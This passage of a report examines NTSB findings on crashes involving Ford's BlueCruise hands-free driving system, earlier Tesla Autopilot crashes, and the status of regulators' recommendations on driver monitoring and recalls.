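Ford's defence is that its safeguards worked as designed and that most incidents came from inattention or misuse, Jacobs reports. The safeguards did largely work as designed, and the design is the problem. The timer reset when it was supposed to, and the cruise control ignored stationary vehicles as intended. After the NTSB's findings, Ford pointed out that one driver was drunk and promised to consider the recommendations seriously, according to CBT News.

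Ford also told The Wall Street Journal that its technology is safer than unassisted driving "if drivers pay attention". That claim excludes lapses in attention, which are what went wrong in both crashes. The company cited more than half a billion miles of use, but calculating a crash rate also requires a complete count of crashes, which Ford had no reliable way to make.

### What became of the earlier recommendations

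The NTSB had seen much of this in four Tesla crashes, and found overreliance on automation in all of them. In May 2016 a driver using Autopilot died near Williston, Florida, when his car hit a lorry crossing the road. During 37 minutes with Autopilot on, the car had detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. In 2018 a Tesla hit a parked fire engine in Culver City, California, and another left its lane and hit a barrier in Mountain View while its driver was playing a game on his phone. A crash at Delray Beach, Florida, in 2019 closely resembled the one in Williston.

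Several of the recommendations from those investigations came up again in the Ford cases.

| Recommendation | First made | Position in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Define and record data on automation in crashes (Department of Transportation and NHTSA) | 2017 | Closed as unacceptable and replaced by a new recommendation |
| Keep systems from working where they were not designed to (six carmakers) | 2017 | Ford was not one of the six, but limits hands-free mode to mapped roads |
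| Judge attention by something better than steering torque (six carmakers) | 2017 | Progress acceptable at five companies and unacceptable at one |
| Set performance standards for driver monitoring (NHTSA and SAE International) | 2020 | Replaced by a call on NHTSA to require such monitoring |

Ford had already adopted two of the main safeguards suggested by the Tesla crashes, a camera and a restriction to suitable roads, but drivers still stopped paying attention. Tesla agreed in December 2023 to recall about two million vehicles to add safeguards, but federal regulators have not issued the rules that some of the recommendations required.

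In 2026 the NTSB asked NHTSA to require cars with Level 2 systems to have better driver monitoring, record data on the automation, and notify their makers of reportable crashes. It also repeated an earlier request for technology that stops drunk drivers. It asked Ford to keep AEB switched on whenever BlueCruise is in use and to tighten the speed tolerance. It asked the Department of Transportation to cover maximum speeds in industry-wide guidelines, but it did not tell Ford to cap hands-free driving at a speed from which the car can be expected to stop, which was the first requirement from the analysis of the imaginary car.

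The NTSB's letters of 14 April asked for replies within 90 days. Both of its requests to Ford concern new vehicles, so they would not affect the Mach-Es already on the road, but a recall could. NHTSA opened a defect investigation of BlueCruise in April 2024 and upgraded it in January 2025 to the stage required before a recall. The investigation covers 129,222 vehicles, according to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates probe into Ford’s BlueCruise following fatal crashes*. No recall appears to have followed by early December 2026.

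Ford is expanding BlueCruise. Drivers have covered a billion hands-free miles with it (Dnistran, *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*). On 3 December Ford announced a second generation, due in 2027 on a pickup, that will drive from motorway entrance to exit while the driver watches (Levin, *Ford's Next-Generation Hands-Free System Aims To Take On Tesla FSD*). Ford developed it in-house, partly because suppliers' closed systems had restricted its access to data from the current version (VietnamPlus, *Ford ra mắt hệ thống lái rảnh tay thế hệ mới*). Better access will help Ford find out about fatal crashes only if the new cars also report when an airbag inflates and whether BlueCruise was on.
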